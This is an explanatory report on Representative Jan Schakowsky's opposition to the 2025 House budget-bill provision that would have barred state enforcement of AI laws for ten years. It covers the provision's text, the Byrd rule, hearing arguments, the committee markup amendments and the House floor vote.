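# Jan Schakowsky's opposition to the 2025 federal moratorium on state AI laws

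## What would the moratorium have done, and why did it come before Schakowsky's committee?

In May 2025, Republicans on the US House Energy and Commerce Committee added a provision to a budget bill that would have barred states and local governments for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate artificial intelligence. Jan Schakowsky, an Illinois Democrat on the committee, opposed this moratorium as a gift to large technology companies. Supporters argued that a "patchwork" of differing state laws would hold back American AI firms, and that Congress should set the rules.

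Schakowsky, who had recently announced her retirement, was the ranking member (the senior member of the minority party) on the committee's Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade, which handles consumer protection. She was among the committee Democrats who objected quickly to the text, according to Nextgov's *House budget bill would put 10-year pause on state AI regulation*. They had little time to do anything else, because the committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, released the text on Sunday, May 11, and the full committee began its markup (the meeting at which members debate, amend and vote on a bill) on Tuesday, May 13.

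### Why a ban on state laws was in a budget bill

On April 10, 2025, the House adopted a budget resolution that instructed the Energy and Commerce Committee to change laws in its field to cut the deficit by at least $880 billion over ten fiscal years. The figure appears in a memo by the committee's majority staff, *Full Committee Markup on May 13, 2025* (2025). Such instructions start reconciliation, a procedure that lets a budget bill pass the Senate by a simple majority, without the 60 votes that ordinary bills need to end debate. The committee split its work into four texts and put the AI section in the one on communications, after a plan to auction radio spectrum. The AI section contributed nothing to the $880 billion in deficit cuts and, on its face, would have spent $500 million.

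The budget bill was attractive because it needed fewer votes to pass the Senate. In *The House Reconciliation Bill's AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2025) judged that the moratorium almost certainly lacked the support to pass there as an ordinary bill.

But the Byrd rule limits what a reconciliation bill can include. Any senator can object to a provision that does not change federal spending or revenue, or whose budget effect is "merely incidental" to some other purpose. If the presiding officer agrees, the provision is removed unless 60 senators vote to overturn the ruling. In practice, the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, hears both parties beforehand, and the majority normally removes whatever she finds out of order.

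A bare ban on state AI laws neither spends nor raises money. But Weil noted that a provision with no direct budget effect can still survive if it is a necessary term or condition of one that has such an effect, which is why the neighboring $500 million mattered. In *US House committee seeks moratorium on state AI rules*, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan, who heads the Washington office of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reconstructed the argument that the committee seemed to be preparing. In this argument, the Commerce Department is to modernize by buying commercial AI, but differing state laws slow the spread of commercial AI, so the department cannot modernize efficiently unless the states hold off. Justin Hendrix reported in *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (2025) that Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, argued along similar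 lines at the markup.

The argument is weak because nothing in the section made the Commerce money depend on the ban, and the ban would have covered state rules on deepfakes or hiring that have no evident connection to what software a federal department buys. Weil also cited the parliamentarian's 2021 advice that a higher federal minimum wage did not belong in a reconciliation bill. The Congressional Budget Office had found that the wage increase would substantially affect the budget, and no one had shown a comparable effect for the moratorium.

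### What section 43201 contained

Members had before them the text in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Print* (2025). Section 43201(a) would have given the Department of Commerce $500 million, available until September 30, 2035. Subsection (b) would have required the department to spend it on replacing old business systems with commercial AI and automated decision systems, on adopting AI models that make its work more efficient, and on cybersecurity.

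Under subsection (c), the moratorium, no state or "political subdivision" (such as a county or city) could "enforce any law or regulation" regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years after enactment. Legislatures could still have passed AI laws, but those laws would have had no force until the ten years ended. The ban covered existing laws as well as new ones, although Nextgov described it as a ban on new laws. It is less clear whether it would have stopped private lawsuits under state AI laws, since it named only governments. But the drafters listed "civil liability" among the burdens that could bring a law under the ban, which suggests that they meant to reach such suits too.

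Subsection (d) defined its terms broadly. An AI system was any data system, software, hardware, application, tool or utility that runs even partly on AI. An automated decision system was any process run by computer and based on AI, machine learning, data analytics or statistical modeling, if it produced a "simplified output", such as a score or a recommendation, "to materially influence or replace human decision making". Because statistical modeling or data analytics alone was enough, the term would have covered much software that few people would call AI, such as an ordinary credit-scoring formula.

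Federal law can override state law on the same matter, a power called preemption. Congress often uses it to replace many state standards with one national standard, but Section 43201 set no national standard. Weil called this unprecedented at such breadth and named two narrower laws as the nearest cases: the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which barred states from regulating airline "rates, routes, or services", and a 1998 law on internet taxes. Zweifel-Keegan doubted that a bare moratorium was quite the same as preemption, which in his view requires the federal government to commit to a policy of its own, but the practical result for a state would have been the same.

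### The exceptions, and the word "and"

Subsection (c) also contained a "rule of construction" with four clauses, which described laws that states could go on enforcing:

- (A) laws whose "primary purpose and effect" is to remove legal obstacles to AI or make it easier to deploy or operate;
- (B) laws with the primary purpose and effect of simplifying licensing, zoning, procurement and similar procedures so as to speed the adoption of AI;
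- (C) laws that place no substantive requirement on AI (on its design, performance, data handling, documentation and so on), unless the requirement comes from federal law, or from a generally applicable law that treats comparable non-AI systems in the same manner;
- (D) laws that charge no fee or bond, unless the charge is reasonable, based on cost and the same for comparable non-AI systems.

Most of the disagreement is over clause (C). Zweifel-Keegan, who remarked on its nested double negatives, read it as protecting any technology-neutral law. On his reading, a state could still apply its civil rights, consumer protection and privacy statutes to companies that use AI, as long as they treat a harm the same way whether or not AI caused it. The moratorium would then have blocked laws that single out AI, such as Colorado's act on high-risk AI systems and the provisions on automated decisions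 in most of the 19 state privacy laws. He was unsure whether it would have blocked state rules for governments' own use of AI or Illinois's law on biometric data.

Weil disagreed with supporters' claim that the section exempted generally applicable laws. He found no basis for it in the committee's text or in the one the House later passed. The wording helps his case because "and" joins the four clauses, so on a literal reading a law had to satisfy all of them to be exempt. A general statute against consumer fraud does not exist to promote AI, so it fails clause (A) and would not have been exempt even if it passed clause (C).

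Republicans revised the section before the House voted, which makes it harder to believe that this was a drafting mistake. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Comparative Print* shows that they merged clauses (A) and (B) with an "or" between them but kept the "and" that tied the result to the other two clauses. A law still had to both favor AI and place no special burden on it. The revision also limited the ban to AI "entered into interstate commerce" and added a separate exception for any provision whose violation carries a criminal penalty.

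Supporters could also argue that a general fraud statute does not "regulate" AI and therefore needs no exception. A court might well have agreed, although the revised ban was broader, covering laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI. The staff memo does not clarify the issue, because it gave subsection (c) only one sentence and left out the exceptions.

### Where the idea came from

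Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a center-right think tank, proposed a "learning period" for AI in May 2024, according to Hendrix. Thierer counted more than 700 federal and state AI proposals and wanted Congress to hold back burdensome new federal mandates as well as state and local laws. He modeled the idea on the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states from taxing internet access or singling out online commerce for tax.

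Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, used both the phrase and the precedent at a hearing the week before the House markup. He credited the 1998 law with helping the internet economy grow and called it a ten-year moratorium, though its initial term was three years, as Zweifel-Keegan noted. Cruz then asked four technology executives whether they would support a ten-year learning period "or some form of federal preemption". Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that he was not sure what a ten-year learning period meant, but that a single federal approach with a light touch sounded great, and the others agreed. Their answers endorsed a single national standard but gave only weak support to a decade without state enforcement or a national standard.

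The House text appeared a few days later. According to Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition*, Guthrie said the language came from Obernolte and members of the bipartisan House AI Task Force, which Obernolte had co-led. Zweifel-Keegan inferred from the timing that the two chambers had coordinated. When Privacy Daily asked Cruz about this, he said only that discussions were "ongoing".

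The text went further than the idea behind it. In the week of the markup, Thierer was still defending a moratorium on new state laws only. Section 43201 had no such cutoff date, so state AI laws already in force would have lost their effect too. It also left out the federal half of Thierer's 2024 proposal and restrained only the states. The 1998 precedent concerned taxes, which have an obvious tie to interstate trade, whereas the moratorium would have reached nearly every kind of rule a state can make about AI.

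### An Illinois hiring law under the ban

A law from Schakowsky's state shows how the clauses would have worked. Illinois House Bill 3773, enacted on August 9, 2024, and effective January 1, 2026, amends the Illinois Human Rights Act. As summarized in LegiScan's *IL HB3773*, it forbids employers to use AI that "has the effect of subjecting employees to discrimination" on the basis of a protected class, or to use zip codes as a proxy for such classes. It also prohibits using AI without giving notice. The law's definition of AI, quoted in SHRM's *Illinois Amends the Human Rights Act*, covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate predictions, recommendations or decisions.

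Suppose a Chicago employer uses software to score job applicants. The scores rely on zip codes, the software rejects Black applicants at a much higher rate than others, and the employer tells nobody that it uses the software. The software is plainly an automated decision system under section 43201.

Illinois would have lost its claim about notice. An employer that scores applications by hand owes no such notice, so the duty applies only to AI use and fails the "same manner" test in clause (C). Illinois could have replied that the duty binds employers and places no requirement "on" an AI system. But nearly all AI laws bind people or companies, so that argument would have exempted them from the ban too.

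The moratorium would probably have blocked the rule against discriminatory AI, though this is less clear. The Human Rights Act already had a general ban on discrimination in employment, which Byte Back's *Illinois Passes Bill to Regulate Use of Artificial Intelligence in Employment Settings* (2024) describes alongside the new provision. Illinois could have argued that the 2024 rule merely holds software to the standard that human recruiters must already meet. But the rule names only AI, so a court would probably have counted it as specific to AI. The zip-code rule is part of the same provision and would probably have been blocked too. The later exception for criminal penalties would not have helped, because a breach of the amended act is a civil rights violation, not a crime.

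On Zweifel-Keegan's reading, Illinois would have kept its older general ban on discrimination. The rejected applicants could still have brought an ordinary discrimination case under that ban, and also under federal discrimination law, which the moratorium did not touch. But without the notice, they might never have learned that software had scored them. On the literal reading of "and", even the state's general ban might have been open to challenge where the employer had used AI. Charlie Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, found very little agreement among experts on what "generally applicable" means in such proposals, and expected different courts to reach different answers.

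A moratorium enacted in the summer of 2025 would have run until the summer of 2035, leaving House Bill 3773 unenforced for its first nine and a half years. Axios' *Illinois AI laws at risk in U.S. budget bill* listed it among at least three Illinois measures that the ban would have nullified for a decade. An older law, the Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act of 2019, would also have been at risk. According to JD Supra, it requires employers to explain to applicants how AI will assess their video interviews and to get their consent first. Congress never enacted the ban, and House Bill 3773 took effect on schedule in January 2026.

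## What were Schakowsky's objections, and how well do they stand up?

Schakowsky's public case against the moratorium in May 2025 consisted of a press statement and a few minutes of speaking at a hearing. Broadband Breakfast's *House Commerce Proposes 10-Year Ban on State AI Regulations* (2025) reported that she called the ban "a giant gift to Big Tech" on May 12, the day after Republicans released the text. She said it would let AI companies "ignore consumer privacy protections, let deepfakes spread", and "profile and deceive consumers using AI". She also said that day that the ban showed that "Republicans care more about profits than people", according to Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Considers 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Enforcement* (2025).

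Her subcommittee's May 21 hearing on AI regulation quickly became an argument about the moratorium. In her prepared remarks, *Statement of Subcommittee Ranking Member Jan Schakowsky* (2025), she called the ban "a big handout to Big Tech" and asked for "comprehensive federal legislation to protect consumers". Her spoken remarks were blunter and left out the call for federal legislation. According to the official record, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2026), she called the idea "insane" and "reckless" and wanted Congress to say "zero time—zero time—as we watch AI develop, not 10 years". She added, "We haven't done that for anything else."

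Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the full committee's ranking member, used another phrase from that month, "unprecedented giveaway to Big Tech", at the markup, Privacy Daily reported. It is easy to misattribute to Schakowsky because Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts said nearly the same thing on May 21, in speaking time Schakowsky had given her.

While questioning witnesses, Schakowsky complained that Congress had done "nothing, or very few things, to rein in Big Tech". She asked Amba Kak, who co-directs the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, which dangers most needed regulating. Kak named new scams and manipulative AI companions; opaque systems that affect people's education, housing or healthcare; and secret algorithms that use personal data to raise prices or lower wages. She said that without state rules, people would have to rely on slow and costly lawsuits,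 and that some harms cannot be repaired afterwards. Kak had earlier described the suicide of a 14-year-old in Florida who had become attached to a chatbot. Schakowsky replied that if "smart regulation" was needed, Congress should be talking about that. The subcommittee's Republican chairman, Gus Bilirakis of Florida, said he could not agree more, which suggests that the phrase did little to settle the dispute.

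In her remarks, Schakowsky made four objections: consumers would lose protection, large companies would gain, Congress had nothing to replace the state laws with, and ten years was too long. She gave most of them only a sentence, so the arguments behind them come largely from Kak and from other Democrats.

### Would consumers have lost protection?

Supporters replied that most of what people fear from AI is already illegal. Adam Thierer, whose "learning period" proposal inspired the moratorium, told the hearing that states could still enforce their laws on deceptive practices, civil rights and consumer protection. He quoted the Massachusetts attorney general as saying that such laws apply to AI "just as they would in any other context". Obernolte told doubters to "read the freaking bill".

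This reply works well for scams. Kak described a Texas grandmother who got a call in what sounded like her grandson's voice, asking for bail money. That is fraud whether or not software produced the voice. Kak also pointed out that Amazon had cited AI development to defend keeping children's Alexa recordings indefinitely. But the Federal Trade Commission had pursued Amazon under a general children's privacy statute, so the case supports Thierer's argument at least as well as Kak's. The main weakness in the reply is that, as Weil pointed out, the exceptions were drafted in a way that did not clearly protect general statutes.

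The objection about deepfakes is harder to judge. Kak estimated that about half of the AI bills proposed in the states concerned deepfakes, and the moratorium would have covered laws that single out AI-generated images. Two days before the hearing, however, President Trump had signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires platforms to remove sexual images shared without consent, including deepfakes, within two days of a victim's request. The exception for criminal penalties, which Republicans added before the House vote, would also have preserved state deepfake laws that make the conduct a crime. State rules on election deepfakes that carried only civil penalties would have become unenforceable, and there was no federal law to replace them.

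Schakowsky's strongest objection was about profiling. As in the Illinois hiring example, a general discrimination law does little for people who never learn that software was used to evaluate them. MultiState's *Congress' Plan to Break Up the Patchwork of State AI Laws* concluded that the ban would have blocked California's draft rules requiring disclosures about automated decisions and could have affected enforcement of Illinois's biometric privacy law. But MultiState also expected other privacy protections to remain, so her claim that companies could "ignore consumer privacy protections" was too broad.

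Two exchanges late in the hearing, which appear in Hendrix's *Transcript* (2025), helped her side more than the supporters seem to have noticed. Representative Marc Veasey of Texas brought up a *Washington Post* investigation of the New Orleans police, who had secretly relied on facial recognition cameras in a way that was inconsistent with a 2022 city ordinance. Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce answered that, since the city already had an ordinance, this was "an enforcement issue, not an AI issue". But the moratorium was a ban on enforcement, it covered cities, and facial recognition is AI. (Whether it would have reached a city's rules for its own police is less certain.)

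Representative Gabe Evans of Colorado then asked whether states could still keep children safe under the bill. Thierer said "Absolutely" and cited the phrase in the exceptions about a "primary purpose and effect" of removing legal obstacles to AI. He seems to have read it as describing the moratorium's aim, but it sets a test for state laws, and a law written to protect children from chatbots would fail that test.

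Forty state attorneys general from both parties also asked Congress to reject the proposal. Obernolte told Privacy Daily (*House Republican*, 2025) that it was "not shocking" for states to resist losing authority, and he called part of their argument "spurious". The attorneys general did have an interest in keeping their powers, but their offices enforce the general laws Obernolte was relying on, so they also knew better than most what they could and could not do with a general fraud statute.

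### Who would have gained?

Obernolte answered the "gift to Big Tech" charge by arguing that differing state laws favor large companies. He said those companies can cope with a thousand different state laws, while "two innovators in a garage" cannot. Marc Bhargava, a managing director at the venture capital firm General Catalyst, agreed that the largest firms have "buildings full of lawyers". He had founded a digital-asset company that had to follow different rules in different states and struggled to compete with a larger rival that could afford the compliance staff. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics told Broadband Breakfast that broad state frameworks with heavy compliance duties could consolidate the industry.

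The economic reasoning is sound. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, because a company has to read the law and document its system however many customers it has. A fixed cost takes a larger share of a small firm's budget, so removing it helps small firms relative to large ones.

The size of the cost is much harder to determine. The figures at the hearing came mostly from Europe, such as an estimate of 330,000 euros to comply with one element of the EU's AI Act. When Evans asked about the states, Heather conceded that he did not know of good data on what Colorado's law would cost companies, because most of the state laws were not yet in force. The "thousand" laws Obernolte cited were bills, and most bills never pass. Kiowa County Press reported a lower count from the National Conference of State Legislatures, at least 550 bills across 45 states and Puerto Rico in 2025. Alan Friel, a privacy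 lawyer at Squire Patton, told Privacy Daily that only Colorado had a broad AI law, though he expected AI rules to diverge much more than state privacy laws, which mostly overlap.

Large companies might still have gained from the moratorium. They have the most users, so they are the most exposed to state enforcement. Some state rules also apply only to them. California's AI Transparency Act, for instance, covers generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. In a speech published by Capitol Releases, Trahan said that Meta and Google had "long asked for" the provision. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, called preemption of state AI laws a top goal of large technology and AI companies. Kak added that many small businesses buy AI products rather than build them, and would have lost protection against sellers who exaggerate what their products can do.

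So Schakowsky's charge and Obernolte's reply can both be true. The moratorium would have greatly benefited the largest companies, and it might still have narrowed their advantage over startups. The word "gift" fairly describes who would have benefited, but is weaker as a claim about motive, for which she offered no evidence.

Bhargava's testimony also supports the moratorium less than Obernolte suggested when he counted him as a supporter "with some caveats". Bhargava asked for a single federal framework, and he told Representative Laurel Lee of Florida that it should require AI developers to publish standard documentation of their models, as long as the requirement stayed minimal. Section 43201 would have removed the fifty sets of state rules without creating that federal framework.

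### A pause with no federal law behind it

Republicans at the hearing accepted the factual basis for this objection, that Congress had not written a general AI law, and Guthrie had admitted as much at the markup. Members disagreed about whether a moratorium would make such a law more likely. Obernolte thought it would, because a long ban would send the message that "everyone needs to be motivated to come to the table". Trahan and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York thought Congress would have even less reason to act if states were blocked from regulating AI.

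Obernolte drew a serious argument from the history of privacy law. He said that states had passed their own privacy laws first, felt "creative ownership" over them, and then became the main opponents of a single federal standard. If Congress let the same thing happen with AI, it might never pass a national law.

The record only partly supports Obernolte. In 2022, when Democrats controlled the House, the committee approved a national privacy bill, but Speaker Nancy Pelosi of California did not bring it to the floor, objecting that it did not guarantee Californians the protections of their own state law. This fits the pattern Obernolte described, and Bilirakis alluded to it at the hearing when he said that both parties had made mistakes. But a second bipartisan privacy bill failed in 2024, and Pallone said House Republican leaders had killed it under pressure from large technology companies,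 the industry that the moratorium would have relieved.

Incentives also support Schakowsky's position. Companies that face many different state laws have a strong reason to accept a federal statute, including duties they dislike, in return for uniformity. A moratorium gives them uniformity immediately, without any new duties. Consumer groups and states would want a federal law more urgently than before, but they would have less to offer in return. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which the House passed 409 to 2, shows that Congress could legislate on AI without first blocking state laws, at least on a narrow subject where nearly everyone agreed.

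Thierer cited the supporters' favorite precedent, the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, again at the hearing. It shows that Schakowsky's "We haven't done that for anything else" was wrong as a general statement. But Congress renewed that moratorium repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016. Supporters of light regulation can count that as a success, but it doesn't support the idea that a pause on state action is a short step toward a federal rulebook.

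Pallone pointed out in his statement for the hearing that the 2024 report of Obernolte's own AI task force recommended that Congress study preemption and, if it preempted state laws, be precise about definitions and scope. Section 43201 neither provided for a study nor was precise about its definitions and scope.

### Ten years

Obernolte more or less conceded this point. He told the hearing that "no one wants this to be 10 years" and that he would "love to see this be months, not years". He had said much the same at the markup. *Markup of Budget Reconciliation Text* (2025) also records him explaining that the ban would apply only until Congress passed its own preemptive law.

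That is true of any statute, since a later Congress can replace it. The committee's text contained no earlier end date and no clause tying the ban to progress on a federal law. If Congress did nothing, the ban would have run for the full decade, so a member who wanted it to last only months had good reason to put that limit in the bill. Others sympathetic to a moratorium also wanted a shorter one. Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, who had signed his state's AI law and then backed a moratorium, preferred two to four years, as Hendrix reported.

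The pace of AI development makes a ten-year moratorium hard to defend. At the hearing, Bhargava warned against slowing American companies down because AI models change every three to six months. At that rate, the moratorium would have kept states from responding to the next 20 to 40 rounds of change. Stout defended the ban by saying that "we don't really know what AI is yet", which is a reason for caution about detailed rules in 2025 but little reason to restrict states in 2032.

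Still, Obernolte's concession would not have satisfied Schakowsky, because "zero time" rules out a two-year ban as well as a ten-year one. This raises the question of whether she objected to any federal law that overrides the states.

### Had she opposed preemption before?

Schakowsky had opposed overriding state laws in some bills and accepted it in others. In 2015, as the subcommittee's senior Democrat, she opposed the Data Security and Breach Notification Act, partly because it would have overridden stronger state laws. Two years later she backed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have barred states from setting rules on the design, construction or performance of automated vehicles unless those rules were identical to federal standards. States would have kept their usual control over matters such as licensing, registration, insurance and traffic law. The committee approved the bill 54 to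 0 and the House passed it by voice vote, but it never became law.

In 2022, by then chairing the subcommittee, she cosponsored the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, the bill that later stalled under Pelosi. It would have overridden many state privacy laws, including much of California's. Its many exceptions covered general consumer protection laws, civil rights laws and Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which lets people sue companies that collect their fingerprints or face scans without consent. In return, the bill would have limited what data companies could collect nationwide, banned discriminatory uses of data, required large companies to assess the effects of their algorithms, and let individuals sue. The committee approved it 53 to 2, with Schakowsky voting in favor over the objections of California Democrats.

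That vote differs from her position in 2025 mostly because the privacy bill offered a federal standard in exchange for preemption. It would have taken authority from the states, but it would also have given consumers national rights, several of which most states did not offer. The moratorium would have taken away a wider range of state authority without giving consumers anything in return. It also put at risk the Illinois biometric law, which the privacy bill had protected by name.

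The SELF DRIVE Act fits this explanation less well. It would have limited the states as soon as it was enacted, but given the Transportation Department two years to write a central part of the new federal regime, a rule on how manufacturers certify the safety of their vehicles. So Schakowsky was willing to accept some preemption before the federal rules were complete. But the bill covered one kind of product, and a federal agency already had the power to set safety standards for it and order recalls. No agency had comparable authority over AI in general in 2025.

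Her opposition to the 2015 bill suggests that she also cared about how strong the federal law was. In *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery* (June 2026), she attacked a Republican privacy bill because it "blocks stronger state privacy laws". Californians had made the same complaint about the 2022 bill, so her position cannot be that federal law must never displace a stronger state rule. She seems instead to weigh the federal protections a bill offers against the state laws it displaces. The moratorium offered no federal protections, which made it easy to oppose on those grounds.

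## What happened to the Democratic amendments at the May 2025 markup?

Democrats on the Energy and Commerce Committee offered five amendments to the part of the budget bill that contained the moratorium, and the Republican majority rejected them all. Only one, Frank Pallone's proposal to strike the moratorium, was about AI. It failed 24 to 29. Schakowsky supported it but did not offer an amendment herself.

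The markup began at 2 p.m. on Tuesday, May 13, and ended at 4:17 p.m. on Wednesday. Members worked through four texts, starting with energy and the environment. The moratorium was in the third, Subtitle C (Communications), which took roughly three hours, according to *House Commerce Advances $88 Billion Spectrum Auction Plan, Turning Back Amendments* (Casper, 2025). The committee approved the subtitle unchanged, 29 to 24, at nearly 1 a.m. Pallone's amendment was the last of the five, so the debate on the moratorium was probably around midnight. After the vote, Pallone moved to recess until 9 a.m. Republicans voted that down too, and the committee went on to the health text, which included large cuts to Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes.

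### The five amendments

Subtitle C was mostly about radio spectrum. Republicans expected to raise $88 billion by auctioning it, and Democrats wanted some of that money to go to public programs instead of offsetting tax cuts. The meeting summary *Markup of Budget Reconciliation Text* lists these amendments:

| Sponsor | What the amendment would have done | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Troy Carter (Louisiana) | Spend auction proceeds on modern 911 systems | 24–28 |
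| Yvette Clarke (New York) | Spend auction proceeds on a new broadband affordability program | 24–29 |
| Doris Matsui (California) | Require cabinet secretaries to take cybersecurity training before auctions could resume | 24–29 |
| Jennifer McClellan (Virginia) | Prevent conflicts of interest in the use of auction proceeds | 24–29 |
| Frank Pallone (New Jersey) | Remove the moratorium | 24–29 |

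Richard Hudson of North Carolina, who chaired the communications subcommittee, responded to the first four amendments. He agreed that 911 systems were out of date but wanted further discussion of the cost, and he dismissed Matsui's proposal as politics.

The records of the session differ slightly. The Democrats' action sheet, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Full Committee Markup* (2025), lists only the amendments from Clarke, McClellan and Pallone, but its roll-call numbers skip 10 and 12, suggesting two more votes. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Roll Call Vote # 12* (2025) records the 24–29 vote on Matsui's amendment, with Schakowsky in favor. Roll call 10 was presumably the vote on Carter's amendment. Casper gives that vote as 24–29, one more vote against than in the meeting summary, but the amendment failed either way.

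S&P Global (2025) reported that Republicans defeated "several" Democratic amendments to the moratorium. This appears to be a mistake, because Pallone's was the only amendment to the moratorium that came to a vote. The other four amendments all concerned the spectrum auctions. Pallone's amendment was labeled COMM19, so Democrats had probably drafted more amendments than they offered, and some of the unoffered ones may have dealt with AI.

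### The debate over striking the moratorium

Robin Kelly, another Illinois Democrat, had already argued in the opening discussion that the moratorium would let large technology companies deploy dangerous products nationwide. Pallone said it would leave states "powerless" to respond to threats from AI. Matsui called it a "slap in the face to American consumers" and, as Hendrix reported, pointed to California laws against harms that federal law does not clearly cover.

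Kathy Castor of Florida called the ban a "shocking surprise addition" and read out letters from groups that opposed it, including Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media. Her complaint about surprise was fair. Republicans had released the text only two days earlier, which also left state legislators little time to respond. On the day the markup began, the National Conference of State Legislatures asked the committee to drop the moratorium and warned that it might violate the Byrd rule, according to Privacy Daily.

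Lori Trahan spent much of her time on a contrast with Medicaid. Under the bill, she said, people would have to fill in "mounds of paperwork" to prove that they were working, while technology companies "won't have to show their work at all". That has little bearing on whether state AI laws are any good. In the same remarks, which her office published as *Trahan Rips GOP Giveaway to Big Tech Billionaires in Reconciliation Package*, she asked Republicans a harder question, which was why they were so optimistic that Congress could pass meaningful protections on AI when it had failed to do so on privacy and children's online safety. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez made a similar point, saying that Congress had not enacted any of the proposals from Jay Obernolte's own AI task force, and she blamed lobbying by the technology industry.

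Scott Peters of California thought that federal preemption might be appropriate for AI but that ten years was too long. He voted to strike the moratorium anyway, and he had little alternative, because nobody in either party offered an amendment to shorten it. So the 24 members who voted to strike it did not necessarily all agree with Schakowsky, who a week later rejected a pause of any length. A two-year version might have split the Democrats, and it would have tested Obernolte's assurance that nobody wanted the ban to last ten years.

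Obernolte was the moratorium's main defender. The meeting summary names only one other Republican, Laurel Lee of Florida, as speaking against Pallone's amendment. Obernolte agreed that AI needed regulation but thought Congress should be the one to regulate it, because so much AI deployment is "obviously interstate commerce" and because conflicting state laws hurt entrepreneurs most. He also claimed that the moratorium would protect federal spending on AI and would last only until Congress passed its own law.

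Republicans needed the claim about federal spending to satisfy the Byrd rule, but it fits poorly with his other arguments, because the burden on entrepreneurs has nothing to do with the Commerce Department's computers. States generally cannot regulate federal agencies directly, so any burden on the agencies would have had to come through the companies that sell to them.

The text the House later passed, which appears in the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025), made the $500 million available only until September 30, 2034, a year earlier than in the committee's version. A 10-year moratorium enacted in the summer of 2025 would have outlasted the money by about nine months.

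The text did not provide for the ban to end before ten years, so a new federal AI law would not automatically have lifted it. If Congress had regulated only the most advanced AI models, for example, the ban could have stayed in force for hiring software and deepfakes until 2035. Before the floor vote, Republicans rewrote the sentence that contained the ten-year term but kept the term.

Obernolte may well have expected Congress to act quickly, but the federal AI bill he later wrote with Trahan, one of the moratorium's fiercest critics, was still a discussion draft in June 2026, more than a year after the markup. It was titled the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*.

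### Schakowsky's part in the session

The meeting summary names Schakowsky among 15 Democrats who supported Pallone's amendment in the debate, presumably the members who spoke. She must also have voted for it, because it received 24 votes, the committee had 24 Democrats, and Trahan's office reported that every Republican on the committee voted no. The Democrats' action sheet does not credit her with an amendment to any of the four texts.

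Schakowsky's remarks are harder to establish because there seems to be no published transcript. The House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Markup of 4 Committee Prints, Full Committee* (2025) links to a livestream and Pallone's opening statement, but not to anything from her.

Treon, in *House Republicans Push 10-Year Ban on State AI Regulation*, took Schakowsky's "giant gift to Big Tech" line from a written statement she had issued on May 12, not from the markup debate. S&P Global used the same statement and included a sentence on privacy, in which she accused Republicans of "going after states" after stopping a national privacy law the year before.

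Schakowsky's May 14 statement on the committee's approval of the bill discussed only health care, not AI. In *Representative Schakowsky Condemns Committee Passage of Republican Reconciliation Bill Stripping Health Coverage* (2025), she called the vote "one of the most shameful moments" of her more than two decades in Congress. She said nearly 150,000 people in her district relied on Medicaid, and she criticized the bill's provisions on Planned Parenthood and care for transgender youth.

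Her priorities that day are understandable, since the bill would cut $715 billion from Medicaid and end health coverage for at least 13.7 million people, according to Congressional Budget Office estimates cited by Trahan's office. The moratorium was a side issue by comparison, even for one of its more outspoken opponents. Schakowsky returned to it a week later, when her subcommittee held its hearing on AI regulation.

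### From the committee to the House floor

The House Budget Committee voted down the whole budget bill on May 16, IAPP reported, but Republicans revived it within days. By May 21 it was before the Rules Committee, which decides what amendments the House may consider on the floor.

Luz Rivas, a California Democrat who was not on the Energy and Commerce Committee, filed an amendment there to strike the moratorium. Jim McGovern of Massachusetts, the senior Democrat on the Rules Committee, moved to let the House vote on it. His motion failed 4–8, with all four Democrats in favor and eight of the nine Republicans against. (The ninth did not vote.)

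The House Rules Committee's *Providing for Consideration of the Bill (H.R.1) to Provide for Reconciliation* (2025) records 31 Democratic motions, on subjects from food assistance to a tax on gun silencers. The majority defeated every one, so Republicans were not giving the moratorium special protection. The committee then sent the bill to the floor under a closed rule, which allows no further amendments. As a result, the House never voted on the moratorium separately.

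Republicans made some changes of their own before the floor vote. The most important was an exception for laws that carry criminal penalties, which Tech Policy Press traced to the Rules Committee stage. An Energy and Commerce Committee spokesperson told IAPP that the revisions followed consultation with consumer protection groups. The changes were meant to let states keep enforcing laws against child sexual abuse material and to preserve criminal penalties for abuses of AI.

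The exception did little for privacy or hiring rules, which states usually enforce through civil penalties and lawsuits, and it would have given state legislatures an incentive to make violations crimes. A state that wanted employers to disclose their use of hiring software, for example, could have kept its rule enforceable by making nondisclosure a crime. Companies would then have faced harsher rules than the civil ones the moratorium was supposed to spare them.

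The Rules Committee made a smaller change in a package of amendments it folded into the bill. The earlier wording barred states from enforcing "any law or regulation" that restricted AI, which a court might have read to include federal laws. State attorneys general enforce some federal statutes, including the children's online privacy law. The new wording limited the ban to the laws of states and their local governments, which made it clearer that attorneys general could still enforce those federal statutes.

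On May 22 the House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214, with one member voting present, according to MeriTalk. Every Democrat who voted, including Schakowsky, opposed it. A single Republican who felt strongly about the moratorium could have defeated the bill by switching sides. The vote is still poor evidence of how much support the moratorium had, because members who wanted the tax cuts but disliked the moratorium had to accept both or vote against both. The moratorium also began on page 277 of a bill of more than a thousand pages, and IAPP noted that taxes and spending received far more attention.

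## Why did the Senate remove the moratorium, and what has Schakowsky said of later attempts?

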